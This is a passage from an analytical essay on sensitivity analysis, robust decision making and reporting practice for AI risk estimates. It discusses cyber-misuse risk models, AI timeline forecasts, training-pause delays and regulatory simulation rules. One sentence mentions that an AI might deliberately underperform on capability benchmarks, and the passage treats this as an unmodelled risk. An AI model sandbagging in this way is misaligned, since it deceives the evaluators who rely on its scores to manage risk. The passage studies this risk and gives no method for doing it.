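*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached estimated the effect of AI in one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for that model alone, in two rounds. For the other eight models, the researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security experts.

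In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. It reduced the damage in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason given in the language model's explanations was that AI tools might get in the way of experienced attackers. But the researchers also noticed that the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which can lower the calculated risk. For example, if a factor's baseline distribution runs from 1 to 30 with a most likely value of 2, its PERT mean is 6.5. If the language model raises the most likely value to 2.5 but gives a range of only 1 to 6, the mean falls to 2.8. The calculated risk then drops by more than half, even though the higher most likely value implies that AI helps the attacker. The count of seven therefore depends partly on the width and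 symmetry of the language model's ranges.

The size of the result can also depend on whether humans or a language model make the estimates. In the one model that both estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The language model also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, although it had been told that such an AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

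Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. But some comparisons may also be unreliable. The language model differed from the humans mainly on quantities, so it may understate the importance of extra attackers relative to better attacks.

The methodology paper only proposes a sensitivity analysis, but the cyber paper includes one. It reports Borgonovo's delta index for each of the four factors, in all nine models and at three levels of AI capability:

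δᵢ = ½ × the average over xᵢ of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy

Here f(y) is the probability density of total damage, and f(y | xᵢ) is the density once factor *i* is known. The index is 0 if knowing the factor does not change the density, and it approaches 1 if the two densities barely overlap. Murray and colleagues observe that no single factor is enough to explain the distribution of total damage, and conclude that all four contribute about equally. This does not follow, because in the invented example no single factor explains everything either, but damage per success contributes eleven times as much variance as the number of attackers. Their analysis also treats the probability of success as one factor, so it cannot show which step of an attack is most uncertain.

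A separate calculation uses Shapley values to divide the increase in damage among the factors. For a product on a logarithmic scale, each factor's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of its mean with AI to its mean without AI. If AI doubles the probability of success and increases the number of attackers by half, the credits are 0.69 and 0.41, or 63% and 37%. No factor had the largest share in all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker never had the largest share. These shares measure contributions to the predicted increase, not to its uncertainty, so a factor that AI would certainly double gets a large share even though the doubling is not in doubt.

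### What independence leaves out

If the four factors in the invented example are independent, the 90% range for annual damage is about $0.65 million to $154 million. But an attack that succeeds more often will probably attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this link but leave it out for simplicity. If the logarithms of each pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the range would widen to between $0.2 million and $490 million. The expected damage would rise from about $40 million to $166 million, even though the estimate for each factor would stay the same.

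Dependence between the steps of an attack matters too. If half of all attackers are skilled and complete each step with a probability of 0.9, and the other half with a probability of 0.1, the average for each step is 0.5. Multiplying five averages gives a 3% chance of completing five steps, but the true figure is 30%, because nearly everyone who gets past the first steps is skilled. The SaferAI method addresses this by having experts estimate the probability of each step given success at the previous one. That works if the experts imagine only the attackers who have got that far, which is hard to do for ten steps in a row.

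### Disagreement as an input

To keep each expert's answers together, the simulation picks an expert at random and draws every factor from that person's distributions. Suppose one expert expects 50 attackers and a success rate of 1%, and another expects 200 attackers and 4%. With ten attempts per attacker and $500,000 per success, their totals are $2.5 million and $40 million, an average of $21.25 million. If the simulation instead picked an expert at random for each factor, it would also combine one expert's number of attackers with the other's success rate. Both combinations give $10 million, which would lower the average to about $15.6 million.

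Now suppose the first expert expects 50 attackers and a success rate of 4%, and the second expects 200 attackers and a success rate of 1%. Both experts' answers give total damage of $10 million, even though they differ by a factor of four on each input. Combining one expert's number of attackers with the other's success rate would still produce totals from $2.5 million to $40 million.

An evaluator can treat the choice of expert as another input, like the switch between two structures of the adverse regime. Suppose the two experts are certain of their own figures for attackers and success but both use the earlier ranges for attempts and damage. The choice of expert explains 44% of the variance on the logarithmic scale for the first pair and none for the second. If the share is high, the evaluator should probably ask the experts why they disagree before collecting more data on anything else.

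Drawing from one expert at a time also affects the delta indices. A draw with 200 attackers probably came from the second expert, so the index for the number of attackers partly reflects that expert's opinions about everything else. Within each expert's answers, the simulation still draws the factors independently, so it cannot represent an expert who thinks that if they are wrong about the number of attackers, they are probably wrong about the attackers' success too.

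Picking experts with equal probability is also a judgement. In the ransomware study, one expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave identical answers for every benchmark task. Each of these two experts supplied a ninth of the draws. Experts should give wider ranges when their estimates are far from the group's average, but Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between width and distance averaged only 0.38, and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. Recalculating the damage with one expert left out at a time would show how much the result depends on each of them, but would not reveal an error they all share.

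### Varying the roots of a Bayesian network

SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams where an arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. A variable with no incoming arrows, called a root, needs only its own probability. Every other variable needs a table with a probability for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for deciding when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. It suggests finding the variables that matter by changing the roots' probabilities and observing the effect on the final risk.

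A small invented network has two roots. One is whether attackers have an AI that writes expert phishing messages, and the other is whether the company uses logins that resist phishing. The table for a successful break-in is:

| | Ordinary login | Resistant login |
|---|---|---|
| No expert AI | 10% | 2% |
| Expert AI | 30% | 4% |

If both roots have a probability of 50%, the probability of a break-in is 11.5%. Raising the probability of expert AI from 0 to 100% increases it from 6% to 17%. Raising the probability of resistant logins from 0 to 100% reduces it from 20% to 3%, so logins have the larger effect. For independent roots, the result always changes in a straight line as one root's probability changes:

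P(break-in) = (1 − a) × P(break-in without expert AI) + a × P(break-in with expert AI)

where *a* is the probability of expert AI. Two calculations therefore reveal the entire effect of a root, but only with the other root fixed. At a company that certainly has resistant logins, expert AI adds two percentage points, compared with 20 at a company that certainly lacks them.

The network can also reason backwards. After a break-in, the probability that the attackers had expert AI rises from 50% to 74%.

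Changing the roots does not change the table, which in models of misuse often contains the boldest judgements. In SaferAI's networks the roots are benchmark scores, which anyone can measure by testing an AI. Experts judge what a given score implies for the number of attackers or the damage they do. Those judgements are further down the network, so an evaluator has to vary them directly. In the small network, raising the 30% entry to 40% adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, because the combination it applies to occurs a quarter of the time.

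Jackson and colleagues favour Bayesian networks over Monte Carlo simulation partly because the latter typically needs historical data. This overstates the difference, since SaferAI runs Monte Carlo simulations on a Bayesian network using distributions from experts. Either method can run on expert judgements without data, but its results are then no more reliable than those judgements. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the available data may be too limited to support conclusions about thresholds, and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand.

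The SaferAI models assume that benchmark scores are accurate, but testers may fail to draw out an AI's full ability, or the AI may deliberately underperform. The models leave out the probability of such an underestimate. Murray and colleagues expect that it would be the most influential parameter if added, because it would affect every risk model at once.

### The growth curve behind AI 2027

Forecasts of AI progress depend on judgement in a similar way. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. One of its supporting timeline models extrapolated the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. In the model's faster version, each doubling of this length took 10% less time than the one before.

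In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal argued that this curve had little support in theory or data and largely determined the forecast. The arithmetic shows why. If the first doubling takes six months, then *n* doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so even infinitely many take only 60. The time until AI can do 1,000-hour tasks is then:

| Length of task AI can do now | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
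|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 1 minute | 16 | 96 months | 49 months |
| 1 second | 22 | 132 months | 54 months |

Under the accelerating curve, starting with AI 3,600 times less capable would delay its arrival by only 15 months. A sensitivity analysis that varied the starting point would show that it has little effect, but the more important finding is that the curve is the reason.

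The forecasters acknowledged some mistakes but defended the acceleration, partly because each further doubling may require fewer new skills. This is plausible, since an AI that can complete two-month tasks may need little more to complete four-month ones. But the argument supports only some acceleration, not 10% in particular. At 5% per doubling, the first row of the table would be 48 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, a difference the title had obscured.

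Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, now uses a different model, in which AI speeds up AI research. This model also depends on judgements. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. Splitting the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same figure (2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74) and turns METR's range into 1.2 to 2.4. Largely because of this evidence, all the forecasters came to expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish had previously given it a 50% chance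 of arriving before 2029.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tested another assumption with a modified version of the model. It divides research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, into two parts. One part concerns whether results from small experiments hold at a larger scale, and the other whether the measured results reflect real value. The second is hard to train because success is hard to measure. If it improves by half a standard deviation per year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029. If it improves by three, as the AI Futures Project assumes for research taste, the date is June 2027. One judgement that nobody can yet check moves the forecast by 20 months.

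### How much time a delay would buy

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and adds that the model used for this estimate probably underestimates the postponement slightly.

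Both statements can be true, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in a race and Lifland was describing when a danger arrives. The estimate of two to three days depends heavily on the assumption that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. That is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so in effect more than 90% of the progress in the model continues without the new pretraining run. If half of the progress in those weeks depended on the run, the delay would by simple proportion be about three weeks. Evidence on how much progress depends on the run would therefore improve the estimate more than a better forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive.

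Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

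| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
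| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power | Intelligence explosion | about 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

The same 14-day wait delays one milestone by two weeks and another by more than five weeks, so an estimate of the delay means little unless the milestone is specified. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods cause only short delays because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A rule that covered only major new models would leave companies free to use the improvements in between. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the rough agreement between the two sets of results is weak evidence for the model's assumptions.

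These delays may be less uncertain than the dates. Each delay is the difference between the dates in two runs, one with the measure and one without, so an error that moves both dates by 20 months cancels out. But errors cancel only partly if a measure works differently when progress is slow. To test for this, an evaluator would change an assumption, such as the growth of research taste, in both runs and report how the delay changes.

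### Language models as judges of public measures

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a language model to estimate how well measures would reduce harm from AI in the media. They started with short stories about political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism, three for each harm. Members of the public had suggested measures after reading them, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. A language model rewrote each story as if a chosen set of measures were in force, and a model trained to match the public's ratings scored the severity of the harm and the number of people affected, both from 1 to 5. Each set of measures then received an overall score:

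score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The 31 measures against political manipulation can form about two billion sets, so the researchers searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets found so far. They also varied the weights α, β and γ. With equal weights, the search selected only a few cheap and popular measures, but it selected many measures of different kinds when harm reduction had the most weight.

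This is a sensitivity analysis of values, which is useful because people can reasonably disagree about how much cost should count. It does not test whether the scores are right. The language model is told which measures are supposed to be in force when it rewrites a story, so a measure that sounds effective may produce a happier ending whether or not it would work. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm reduction and intend the method for choosing which measures to study further. The costs are also judgements, made by the researchers themselves with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Repeating the search with each rater's costs, other stories and a different language model would show which of the selected measures depend on the rater, the stories or the model.

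## Assumptions that change the decision

Someone deciding whether to approve an AI system or which public measure to choose needs to know which assumptions would change the decision. These may not be the assumptions that change the estimate most.

The two-regime example contains a case of each kind. Suppose a policy is acceptable if it fails in at most 5% of rollouts. Duffey gives no number for his limit, so 5% is only an illustration. Policy A fails in 7.8% and policy B in 2%, so the evaluator rejects A and accepts B. Doubling *p*, the chance per step of entering the adverse regime, roughly doubles the failure rates, to 15.1% and 4%, but the evaluator still rejects A and accepts B.

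Now suppose the limit is 8%, so both policies pass. Duffey's scheme then picks the one with the higher expected utility, which is B, by 8.86 to 8.80. If A earned 1.21 per normal step instead of 1.20, its expected utility would be 8.96 and the scheme would pick A. Neither failure probability would change, so a sensitivity analysis of failure probability would show no effect from this parameter.

Forecasts can also change without affecting a decision. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed predictions of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That judgment is reasonable for a government that would hire technical experts in either case, but less so for one considering a project that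 takes three years to produce benefits.

### Switching values

A switching value is the value of a parameter at which the decision changes. To find it, the evaluator sets the failure probability equal to the limit and solves for the parameter:

Policy A: 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.95^(1/4) ≈ 0.0127

Policy B: p = 0.05

When *p* is below 0.0127, both policies pass, and A has the higher expected utility. Between 0.0127 and 0.05, only B passes. Above 0.05, neither passes, and Duffey's scheme refers the decision to a human or stops the action. The baseline of 0.02 is in the middle range, and *p* would have to fall by 36% or rise by 150% to leave it.

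If the evidence places *p* between 0.01 and 0.04, accepting B is safe throughout that range, but rejecting A is not. The evaluator can therefore approve B now and needs better data only if someone wants to use A.

The utility per adverse step has switching values too. With *p* at 0.02, A passes if an adverse step reduces utility by less than 1.8, and B fails if it reduces utility by 2.33 or more. The baseline is 2.0, so lowering it by just over 10% would change the verdict on A, and raising it by 17% would change the verdict on B. These margins are narrower than those for *p*, but they matter less if the evaluator knows this loss much more precisely than *p*.

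Switching values calculated one at a time can miss combinations of smaller changes that also reverse the decision. Raising *p* to 0.03 gives B a failure probability of 3%, and raising the cost of an adverse step to 2.2 gives it 4%. Both are within the limit, but the two changes together give 5.9%, which exceeds it.

### The limit is a choice too

Duffey describes risk limits as institutional decisions, not objective truths, and notes that a small change in a limit can change which policies pass. The evaluator can vary the limit like any other assumption:

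| Limit on failure probability | A passes if *p* is at most | B passes if *p* is at most | Policies that pass at *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.01 | Neither |
| 3% | 0.0076 | 0.03 | B |
| 5% | 0.0127 | 0.05 | B |
| 8% | 0.0206 | 0.08 | Both |

At the baseline, any limit between 2% and about 7.7% leads to the same verdict, so choosing 3% or 5% makes no difference. At a limit of exactly 2%, the verdict depends on sampling error. B's true failure probability of 2% passes, but Duffey's simulated estimate of 2.035% does not. His scheme lets evaluators apply the limit to either the estimate or the cautious end of its confidence interval, and requires them to record which they used.

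The choice of risk measure also matters. B never loses more than 40 in a rollout, so it would meet any limit of 40 or more on conditional value at risk, however likely the adverse regime was.

It makes little sense to average over a probability distribution of risk limits, as an evaluator might do with *p*. Evaluators can learn what *p* is from more data, but not how much risk people should accept. If they report a separate verdict for each limit, readers can use the verdict for the limit they accept.

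### What it is worth to find out

Before paying for better data, an evaluator can calculate how much the data would improve the decision. The value of information about a parameter X is:

V(X) = E[max over d of E(U | d, X)] − max over d of E(U | d)

Here *d* is the decision and U is the utility. The first term is the average result if the decision-maker learns X and then chooses the best option. The second is the result of the best choice without learning X.

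Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.04. The expected utilities are:

| | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.04 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 15.87 | −2.73 | 6.57 |
| Policy B | 14.08 | 0.18 | 7.13 |

Without further data, B is the better choice, averaging 7.13. Someone who knew *p* would choose A if it were 0.01 and B if it were 0.04, for an average of (15.87 + 0.18) ÷ 2, or 8.02. Learning *p* is therefore worth 0.89 units of utility, and a study that would reduce utility by more than that is not worth doing. The 5% limit doesn't change these choices, because A's failure probability is 3.9% when *p* is 0.01.

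Now suppose that the cost of an adverse step is also uncertain, and equally likely to be 1.9 or 2.2. In the variance analysis of these four combinations, this cost alone explained 59% of the variance in B's failure probability and *p* alone explained 21%. But learning the cost is worth nothing, so an evaluator who spent the research budget on the parameter with the largest share of variance would have wasted it. Both policies spend the same number of steps in the adverse regime, so a higher cost lowers their expected utilities equally, and B is the only one within the 5% limit at either cost. Learning *p* is still worth 0.89.

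Real studies are also imperfect. If a study identifies the right value of *p* 80% of the time, a result of 0.01 leaves a 20% chance that the true value is 0.04. A's average failure probability is then 6.2%, which is above the limit. The evaluator would therefore choose B whatever the study found. The study would have to be right about 90% of the time before it could change the decision. Without the limit, the 80% study would be worth 0.42.

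### Robust decision making and scenario discovery

Calculating the value of information requires a probability for each value of *p*. Robust decision making (RDM), a method developed at the RAND Corporation, is for cases where people cannot agree on these probabilities. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents RDM as a way to use quantitative analysis without first agreeing on a forecast.

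The analyst starts with a proposed plan and looks for conditions in which it would fail. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, one of the original papers, describes a repeated cycle in which the analyst suggests plans that might work well in many futures, finds the groups of futures in which they do badly, and weighs the tradeoffs of protecting against those futures. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applies the approach to water management in California, using statistical analysis of many simulation runs to find the scenarios that matter most to the choice.

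The search for those groups of futures is called scenario discovery. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, explains that its purpose is to find sets of plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable outcomes, so that planners can hedge against them. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, set out the usual steps:

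1. Run the simulation with many combinations of the uncertain inputs.
2. Mark the runs of interest, for example those that exceed a limit.
3. Use an algorithm to find simple rules, such as "*p* is at least 0.03", that describe where the marked runs lie.

Analysts judge a rule by its coverage, or recall (the share of marked runs that fit the rule), and its density, or precision (the share of runs fitting the rule that are marked). A rule should also be easy to understand, which usually means it restricts few inputs.

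For policy B, take six values of *p* (0.01 to 0.06 in steps of 0.01) and four costs per adverse step (1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2). B exceeds the 5% limit in 6 of the 24 combinations. Three possible rules are:

| Rule | Combinations that fit | B exceeds the limit in | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is at least 0.03 and the cost is 2.2 | 4 | 4 | 67% | 100% |
| *p* is at least 0.03 and the cost is at least 2.0 | 12 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
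| *p* is at least 0.03 | 16 | 6 | 100% | 38% |

The first rule never gives a false alarm but misses the two failures at a *p* of 0.06 and a lower cost. The second catches every failure, but half the combinations it flags are safe. Someone deciding when to withdraw B would probably prefer the second, because a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm.

With many inputs, the analyst needs an algorithm to find the rules. The most common one, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with the full range of every input and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the end of one range, choosing the slice whose removal most improves the result. It later checks whether putting any slices back would help.

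EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, applies PRIM to published data from an energy simulation with nine uncertain inputs. Of its 882 runs, 89 were of interest. A rule that restricted six inputs selected only runs of interest, but it covered just 51% of them. A rule that restricted three inputs (the supply of biomass, its backstop price and the elasticity of demand) covered 76% of them, and 72% of the runs it selected were of interest. PRIM found no acceptable second rule for the remaining 21 runs of interest. In a safety evaluation, an analyst would have to examine such runs individually, because they are failures even though no simple rule describes them.

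PRIM's rules set a separate range for each input, so they describe a diagonal or curved boundary poorly. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that can make diagonal cuts, but it did not outperform PRIM or classification trees, the other established method.

Density, like the share of possible driving scenarios that are dangerous, is not a probability. Testing more values of *p* above 0.06 would raise the second rule's density even if nothing in the world changed.

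### Proposals for AI governance

Several authors have recommended this kind of analysis for public measures on AI and for companies' safety rules. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that plans built on contested forecasts either stall because people cannot agree on the assumptions or fail when events turn out differently. His main proposal is a public registry of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan setting out what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority running the registry could then check the plans for gaps and conflicts, but this would not by itself show in which futures the responses fail.

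*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also assumes deep uncertainty. It recommends that regulators be able to act early, that measures respond quickly to change, and that risk thresholds suit complex systems.

Sarma and colleagues come closer to RDM by sorting public measures according to how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. They judge that technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination are worthwhile in any scenario. They favor strict near-term safety requirements only if advanced AI is close, and waiting to see how jobs change only if it is further off. They reached these conclusions by argument, without simulating the measures in many futures.

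They also recommend choosing observable triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger resembles a switching value that someone monitors. But they advise against tying these triggers to automatic responses, because the right threshold is hard to set in advance and the right response depends on circumstances.

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of AI governance, with a simulation, a large set of futures and rules describing where each measure fails. An analyst could start with the existing simulations of how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, vary all their main assumptions together, and look for the conditions in which the delay is too short to be useful.

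### Whether to assign probabilities

One argument for assigning probabilities is that a choice between options often implies them anyway. If *p* is either 0.01 or 0.04, A has the higher expected utility only if the probability that *p* is 0.01 is above about 62%. Someone who chooses A to maximise expected utility implicitly assumes that it is.

Probabilities also prevent remote dangers from getting too much weight. Sarma and colleagues point out that without an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, people can use its mere possibility to justify almost any expense on preparation. They consider some evidence about the future informative, including trends in computing power and investment, but predictions of specific dates unreliable.

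The argument for robustness is that experts may agree on probabilities too late or not at all. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. A single average of their views would hide this disagreement, but they may not need to resolve it to reach a decision. An expert who gives the lower value of *p* a 10% probability would choose B, and so would one who gives it 60%. If a third says 70%, the group knows which disagreement affects the decision.

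A serious objection to robust choices is that they depend on which futures the analyst includes. One common method, minimax regret, compares each option with the best available option in every future. The shortfall is the option's regret, and the method chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Leaving the 5% limit aside, the regrets are:

| | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
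| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 2.90 |
| Policy B | 3.76 | 1.78 | 0 |

With only the last two futures, the method chooses B, whose largest regret is 1.78. Adding the first raises B's largest regret to 3.76, and the method chooses A, even if nobody believes that a *p* of 0.001 is likely. A different robust method, which picks the option with the best worst-case utility, chooses B in both cases.

The same problem affects informal lists of robust measures. Sarma and colleagues recommend their list whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different approach. Elsewhere they warn that many of the preparations may not be ready in time if it arrives sooner, so the list looks less robust once the earliest dates are included.

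Analysts can reduce the problem by including a wide variety of futures and examining where each option fails, instead of relying on one method to choose an option. They still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a judgement about likelihood. Rough probabilities can help. If the other two futures are equally likely, the future in which *p* is 0.001 would need a probability of about 13% for A to have the higher expected utility. An evaluator who is confident that the probability is well below 13% can choose B without estimating it exactly.

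## Reporting the analysis beside the headline estimate

Evaluators need to report the switching values and the most influential parameters beside a risk figure such as "2% of runs fail", because most readers cannot rerun the simulation to find them.

### What a reader needs

Readers first need to know which distribution the scenarios came from. Otherwise they can mistake the rate at which a search found failures for the rate at which the policy fails in use.

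Each parameter also needs a baseline value, a range and a source for both. Without the source, readers can't tell a range based on fleet data from a guess, which they should trust less.

The report should list the parameters that stayed fixed, because they have no row in a sensitivity table and readers may wrongly conclude that they don't matter. Duffey requires evaluators to state which components they randomised and which they held constant. In his two-regime example, only the state of the world varies between runs. The policies, utilities and failure cutoff are fixed, so his confidence intervals cannot reflect uncertainty about how bad an adverse step is.

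A report should name the method of sensitivity analysis, because "We performed a sensitivity analysis" can mean 14 single changes on one seed or thousands of settings with all parameters varying together. It should also give the number of runs, so that readers can judge which differences might be due to chance. In the two-regime example, with 100 rollouts per setting, a parameter with no influence had a total-effect index of 0.18, which a reader who didn't know the number of rollouts could easily mistake for a real effect.

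Sampling error and parameter uncertainty belong on separate lines. If the evaluator merges them into one wide interval, a manager may pay for more computing time when the project needs better data. The ranking of parameters should include interactions, because a parameter that has little effect alone may still matter in combination with others. Readers who distrust the evaluator's ranges can compare the switching values with their own.

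Evaluators usually know of several structural assumptions that they did not test, such as treating a lane change as instantaneous. Listing these assumptions at least lets readers ask about them, though the list will omit any that nobody has noticed. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's study, the combination of instantaneous lane changes and constant speeds hid nearly all the failures of two driver models in one type of scenario.

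With the code and random seeds, other people can repeat the runs and change something the evaluator overlooked. For a language-model agent, they also need the exact version of the model, the prompts and the program that simulates the tools. If the developer has since retired the model, they can only examine the saved rollouts.

### A specimen report

A report on policy B could fit in one table. The ranges and the 5% limit are invented for illustration, and the sampling interval comes from Duffey.

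| Item | Policy B |
|---|---|
| Headline estimate | Fails in 2.0% of runs (total utility of −40 or less) |
| Verdict at the baseline | Acceptable under a limit of 5% |
| Evaluation distribution | 20 steps, starting in the normal regime, with a chance *p* per step of entering an adverse regime that never ends |
| Baseline values | *p* = 0.02 and a cost of 2.0 per adverse step; assumed, not measured |
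| Ranges | *p* of 0.01 or 0.04 and a cost of 1.9 or 2.2, all four combinations equally likely; assumed |
| Held fixed | B's behaviour, utility of 1.0 per normal step, number of steps, failure cutoff |
| Method and runs | 200,000 rollouts at the baseline; exact calculation for the four combinations |
| Sampling error | 1.97% to 2.09% (95% interval) |
| Parameter uncertainty | 0% to 7.8%, with an average of 2.5% |
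| Shares of variance | Cost alone 59%, *p* alone 21%, interaction 21% (rounded) |
| Switching values | *p* above 0.05, or a cost of about 2.33 or more |
| Smaller changes that together reverse the verdict | *p* = 0.03 with a cost of 2.2 |
| Structural assumption tested | A 10% chance per step that the adverse regime ends lowers the failure rate to 0.27% |
| Known but not tested | *p* may change over time; the adverse regime may have degrees of severity |

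This example is simple enough that a formula can replace the code:

P_B = 1 − (1 − p)^m, where m = (21c − 39)/(1 + c), rounded down

Here *c* is the cost per adverse step, and *m* is the last step at which the adverse regime can start and still cause a failure. If the fraction is negative, *m* is 0. A cost of 2.2 gives 7.2/3.2, or 2.25, so *m* is 2. With *p* at 0.04, the failure rate is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. A reader can check every failure rate in the table this way except the one with recovery.

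B exceeds the limit in one of the four parameter combinations, although the headline estimate and sampling interval alone suggest that it is comfortably inside. The range for parameter uncertainty is more than 60 times as wide as the sampling interval. Someone who approves B is assuming that *p* and the cost are not both at the bad end of their ranges, and the evaluator has no data on either.

### What Duffey and the European Union require

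Duffey would have evaluators report three things: the dynamics, interfaces and simplifications in the scenario generator; the targets and procedures they used to calibrate it; and sensitivity analyses over key scenario parameters. The specimen provides the third, but Duffey does not define "key" or specify a method or ranges, so an evaluator who moved two parameters by 1% each could claim to comply.

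The specimen has no calibration to report, because the two-regime world does not represent any real system. Duffey says to read weakly calibrated results as bounds under stated assumptions. The 2% figure is not a bound, because it is neither the highest nor the lowest failure rate that the assumptions allow.

His scheme also issues a certificate with each decision. The certificate records the risk estimates, the limits they met and how the chosen policy compared with the alternatives. An auditor could use it to replay the decision. But he does not list sensitivity results among its contents, so the certificate could show that B met a 5% limit without showing how easily B might have missed it.

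The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which are controlled by one kind of AI policy. Part 4 of its Annex III covers the credibility of simulations that manufacturers use as evidence. Manufacturers must document that they have used sensitivity analysis to identify the parameters most critical to the simulation's output. They must then use robust procedures to calibrate those parameters and describe the uncertainty of any they cannot determine precisely.

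The regulation defines a model parameter as a number that cannot be observed directly and must be inferred from real data. The grip of a simulated tyre might be one. The required analysis therefore mainly tests the simulator rather than the traffic situations it runs. The regulation's general description of sensitivity analysis mentions model inputs, which could include a pedestrian's speed, but the specific duty concerns parameters that influence "the simulation output", which need not be a risk figure. In the BMW example, the rate of one encounter per 50 hours enters the calculation after the simulation has finished, so a manufacturer could meet this duty without varying that rate.

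The required method is also undemanding. The regulation lists "applying a perturbation of the model's parameters" as an acceptable technique, which seems to allow changing one parameter at a time around a single baseline. A separate clause on code verification does require manufacturers to explore combinations of input parameters widely enough to find any that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic, but this catches software faults and does not measure interactions between parameters.

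Part 4 is stricter about uncertainty analysis. Manufacturers must characterise the uncertainty in the input data, the model parameters and the model structure, carry all three through the simulation, and add safety margins that reflect the result. For structural uncertainty, the regulation suggests comparing the output of different modelling approaches whenever possible. A manufacturer that did this properly would have run most of the simulations needed for a full sensitivity analysis, and would only have to work out how much of the spread in the results comes from each source.

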